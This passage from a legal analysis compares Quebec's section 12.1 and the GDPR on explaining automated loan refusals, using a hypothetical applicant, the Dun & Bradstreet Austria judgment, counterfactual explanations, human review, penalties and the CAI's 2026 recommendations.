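The lender could tell Nadia that it estimates risk from income, address history, card use and payment record, with a model trained on past loans. That would be true of every applicant and would give her little to respond to. If the lender instead told her that the missed payment raised her risk estimate from 7.5% to 11%, and that it would otherwise have approved the loan, she would know what to dispute.

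Quebec's wording favours the second kind of answer, because the lender must give the reasons, factors and parameters "that led to the decision". The Gouvernement du Québec takes the same view, stating in its guidance for public bodies that the information is meant to help the person understand the decision and the reasons for it.

"Parameters" is harder to interpret. A sensible reading is that it covers settings such as the 8% cut-off, which Nadia needs in order to know how far she was from approval. In machine learning, the word means the numbers a model learns in training, but a large model has millions or billions of them, and the legislature can hardly have wanted her to receive those.

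The general account is still of some use. It would show her, for example, that the lender considers how long people have lived at their address, which she might think unfair to anyone who has just moved for work. But section 12.1 covers the logic only as far as the lender needs it to explain her own refusal.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the European phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires more than a general description, although the wording seems to call for only that.

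A mobile operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it provided also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

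An Austrian court found against the company in 2019, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had disclosed enough. CK challenged their decision, and the court hearing her case asked an expert what she should receive. The expert said this included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the company to disclose scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

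The Court of Justice chose a different standard, requiring the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result, in a form that let her understand which data it had used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from explaining it. If the real assessment differed from the one the company had described to CK, it would have to explain the difference.

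The Court of Justice of the European Union concluded that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism behind an automated decision and its result. It reasoned that Article 22 lets a person express a point of view and contest the decision, and that she can't do either properly without understanding the reasons.

One letter to Nadia could satisfy both laws. It would list the four facts, identify the missed payment as the main reason, give the cut-off and briefly describe how the software combines the facts. This description matters more in Europe. A Quebec court could adopt the Court's reasoning and ask whether the letter allows her to submit useful observations, but section 12.1 does not state that test.

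### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet could not decide by itself what to withhold as a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person receives. The Court of Justice of the European Union also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

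Section 12.1 contains no exception for trade secrets. The Private Sector Act's general restrictions on access contain no express exemption for them either, as they concern such things as investigations, court proceedings and serious harm to other people. A lender would more likely argue that the details Nadia wants go beyond the "principal" factors. That is a fair reason to withhold the whole formula, but a poor one for not telling her whether an unpaid phone bill was a reason it refused her the loan.

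The CAI can require a business to hand over documents, which would let it check a claim of secrecy without showing the documents to the applicant. However, the Act has no equivalent of the European procedure, in which the company itself must submit the disputed information.

### When nobody can read the model

A simple scorecard adds and subtracts points, and the lender can read the reasons directly from it. That is impossible with a neural network, or with a model that combines thousands of decision trees. The lender can still run the software again on altered versions of Nadia's file and see what happens:

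| Change to Nadia's file | Estimated chance of default | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | Refused |
| No missed payment | 7.5% | Approved |
| Card balance at 50% of the limit instead of 90% | 9% | Refused |
| Two years at her address instead of five months | 10% | Refused |
| Income of $62,000 instead of $52,000 | 10.5% | Refused |

Researchers call the second row a counterfactual explanation because it identifies a change that would have reversed the outcome. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept a similar explanation, telling CK the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. This method doesn't require access to the inside of the model, so the model's opacity is a weak reason for refusing to explain a decision.

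Changing one fact at a time misses combinations, though. A lower card balance and a longer stay at her address might together bring Nadia under 8%. The lender would then have two true explanations and could choose the one she is less likely to dispute. It might tell her to pay down her card and wait, without mentioning the phone bill.

Other methods divide the score among the inputs, for instance by averaging each one's effect over many combinations of inputs. Two such methods can rank the inputs differently for the same refusal, particularly when the inputs are related, as income and card balance often are. A lender should therefore choose its method in advance and apply it to everyone.

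A lender could ask a language model to assess an application and write the explanation, but the explanation may be plausible and still unrelated to what determined the result. Rerunning the assessment without the missed payment is a better way to test whether it affected the result than asking the model to explain the result. An invented reason would fail the European requirement to explain the principles actually applied, and it could hardly count as a reason that "led to the decision" in Quebec.

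These methods show what the software did with Nadia's file, but not whether the lender should use address history at all. She would need other evidence to argue that what the software did was unjust.

### Does the reviewer have to answer?

BLG's *Québec Privacy Law Reform* describes the right in section 12.1 as a right to "submit observations". This is more exact than the common description, a right to have a human review the decision. Even the Commission d'accès à l'information wrote, in its 2025 brief on AI at work, that employees have the right to request a review of fully automated decisions.

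The employee who receives Nadia's observations must be "in a position to review the decision", so he must at least have the authority to reverse the refusal. He would also need access to her file and some understanding of the result, so a call-centre worker who can only log complaints does not qualify.

It is less clear what he has to do once he receives her message about the phone bill. The best reading is that he must consider it, since requiring an employee with the power to review the decision would have little point if he could delete her email unread. But those words do not seem to require him to reconsider the whole application, reply by a certain date or give reasons for upholding the refusal.

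Other parts of the same Act make this harder still. A business that the CAI penalizes can apply for a review, and the reviewer must deal with the application promptly, let the business submit observations, and issue a written decision with reasons. The legislature therefore knew how to provide for a full review, but it didn't provide one for a borrower who is refused a loan. A court might still infer a duty to respond from the purpose of section 12.1, but Nadia can't count on it.

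In Lyon, she could demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't guarantee that she would win or specify how thorough the human review must be. But Article 12 requires the lender to tell her, normally within a month, what it has done about her request. If it has done nothing, it must explain why and tell her that she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. This is a substantial advantage over Quebec, where the employee could consider her observations and reject them without telling her.

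In France, the loan applicant could also complain that the lender had no legal ground for letting software make the decision, but Quebec's law does not require such a ground.

### Should people be able to refuse automation?

The Ligue des droits et libertés (2020), a Quebec civil liberties group, argued in its brief on Bill 64 that extreme surveillance by businesses and the state can reduce people's autonomy and compromise freedom of expression and association. It saw the bill as concerning dignity, reputation and equality as well as data protection.

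That reasoning supports a right to object. If automated assessment can affect a person's autonomy and dignity, telling her about it afterwards is a limited remedy. Nadia may have known before applying that her file looked bad for reasons software would not take into account. With a right to object, she could have asked for a loan officer at the start and explained the phone bill before being refused. Such a right would also oblige lenders to keep staff who can assess applications, without whom the opportunity to submit observations soon becomes a formality.

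Quebec's human rights commission, the Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse, also wanted stronger individual rights. According to its *La protection des renseignements personnels n’est pas qu’une affaire de vie privée*, its recommendations on the bill covered rights to contest an automated decision, demand human intervention and receive an explanation. They also covered a right to object to technology that identifies, locates or profiles people, and to deactivate it.

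The case for allowing automation with safeguards starts with the drawbacks of loan officers, who are slower and more expensive than software and have prejudices of their own. A lender can also rerun software with a missed payment removed from the file to see whether it mattered, but can't run that test on a loan officer who has already seen the file. If objections were common, lenders might have employees approve the software's results with barely a glance. If nobody noticed how little the employees did, the decisions would no longer appear exclusively automated, and applicants would lose the explanation.

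A lender can also avoid the GDPR's prohibition by asking applicants for explicit consent, which many people who need a car will give. The right to object in Article 21 covers processing based on an organization's legitimate interests or a public task, so it wouldn't help Nadia if the lender relied on contract or consent.

These arguments are stronger against a general right to a human decision than against a narrow one. Few customers need a human to decide whether they get a 5% coupon. For credit, housing and employment, where a mistake can seriously harm someone, a right to choose a human decision at the outset seems worth the delay and expense. That right would need a rule against reviewers who are involved in name only, and the applicant should keep her right to an explanation whether a person or a machine decides.

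### Penalties and other remedies

The Act kept the penalty that Bill 64 proposed for businesses, up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Under section 90.1, it applies both to failing to inform a person and to failing to give her the opportunity to submit observations. For an individual who runs a business, the maximum is $50,000.

Before imposing a penalty, the CAI must send the business a notice of non-compliance and let it respond. The business can avoid the penalty by giving the CAI an undertaking to fix the problem and keeping to it. The CAI has two years from the breach to impose a penalty, which is short if the breach is a failure to tell people that the decision to refuse them was automated.

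A lender that never sends the notice risks a penalty. A lender that ignores a request for reasons probably does too, since it has also failed to inform the person under section 12.1. The case is harder if an employee receives Nadia's observations and does nothing with them, because the lender can say it gave her the opportunity to submit them.

The heavier penal fines, up to $25 million or 4% of turnover, apply to a list of offences that does not mention section 12.1. A prosecutor could try to rely on the general offence of using personal information in breach of the law. Disobeying an order of the CAI is a separate offence.

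Nadia's own remedies are less certain. The CAI's tribunal hears disputes about access to personal information and its correction, so it could probably decide whether the lender must show her the information it used. It is less clear whether it could hear a dispute about a refusal to give reasons. She could instead file a complaint, anonymously if she prefers, and ask the CAI to investigate. The English version of section 83 lets the CAI order corrective measures after an inquiry into the collection, retention or communication of information. It does not mention use, and a lender might try to exploit that omission. However, it would be odd if the CAI could fine a business for withholding an explanation but could not order it to provide one.

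If the breach harmed her and was intentional or grossly negligent, a court must award punitive damages of at least $1,000. She would have to prove the harm, perhaps by showing that another lender charged her more while this one withheld its reasons.

No CAI or court decision applying section 12.1 seems to be widely known. Joli-Coeur, Fine and Corosky (2025), in *La Commission d’accès à l’information du Québec maintient la sévérité des exigences*, reported that the CAI oversight division's first decision after Law 25's main changes took effect, dated September 2024, concerned biometric information. According to Gowling WLG's *CAI strengthens its oversight of biometrics and SINs*, the regulator has also scrutinized landlords' collection of social insurance numbers. The firm adds that a limited complaint can lead the CAI to examine a business's wider policies and practices. A complaint about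 one missing explanation could therefore lead it to review all of a lender's refusal letters.

### The CAI's 2026 recommendations

The minister responsible for access to information tabled the five-yearly report of the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) on 11 June 2026. Only one of its 74 recommendations, on algorithmic impact analysis, expressly concerns automated decisions. The CAI did not recommend a duty to answer observations, a deadline for giving reasons or a right to object to automated decisions.

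Some of its other proposals would still help Nadia. The law would state explicitly that inferences made by profiling are personal information, which should settle that her right of access covers her 11% estimate. Businesses would also have to treat creating such an inference as collecting information, and meet the duties to inform that apply to collection. For public bodies, the CAI wants a central register of algorithms and a list, set by law, of what they must publish about each AI system they plan or use.

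It also wants to limit administrative penalties to breaches it can establish objectively, and to add some objective breaches the Act doesn't yet cover. A missing notice is easy to establish, but whether the lender told Nadia the "principal" factors is partly a matter of judgment. The change could therefore weaken the penalty for a bad explanation unless the legislature defined more precisely what an explanation must contain.

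The CAI repeated its request for more resources, which Déziel had supported in 2020. Its annual budget rose from $8.3 million in 2021–22 to $12.2 million in 2026–27, and its authorized staff from 73 to 92 full-time positions, but the CAI considers this too little for its added responsibilities. It also doubts that individual control can protect privacy well enough when organizations have so much more power than the people they deal with, and it suggested that the legislature consider prohibiting some practices outright.

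According to the Commission d’accès à l’information's *Publication du rapport quinquennal 2026* (2026), a parliamentary committee will study the Commission's five-year report and hear from interested people and organizations. The Private Sector Act gives the committee until June 2027, a year after the report's tabling, to examine whether the legislature should amend the law.
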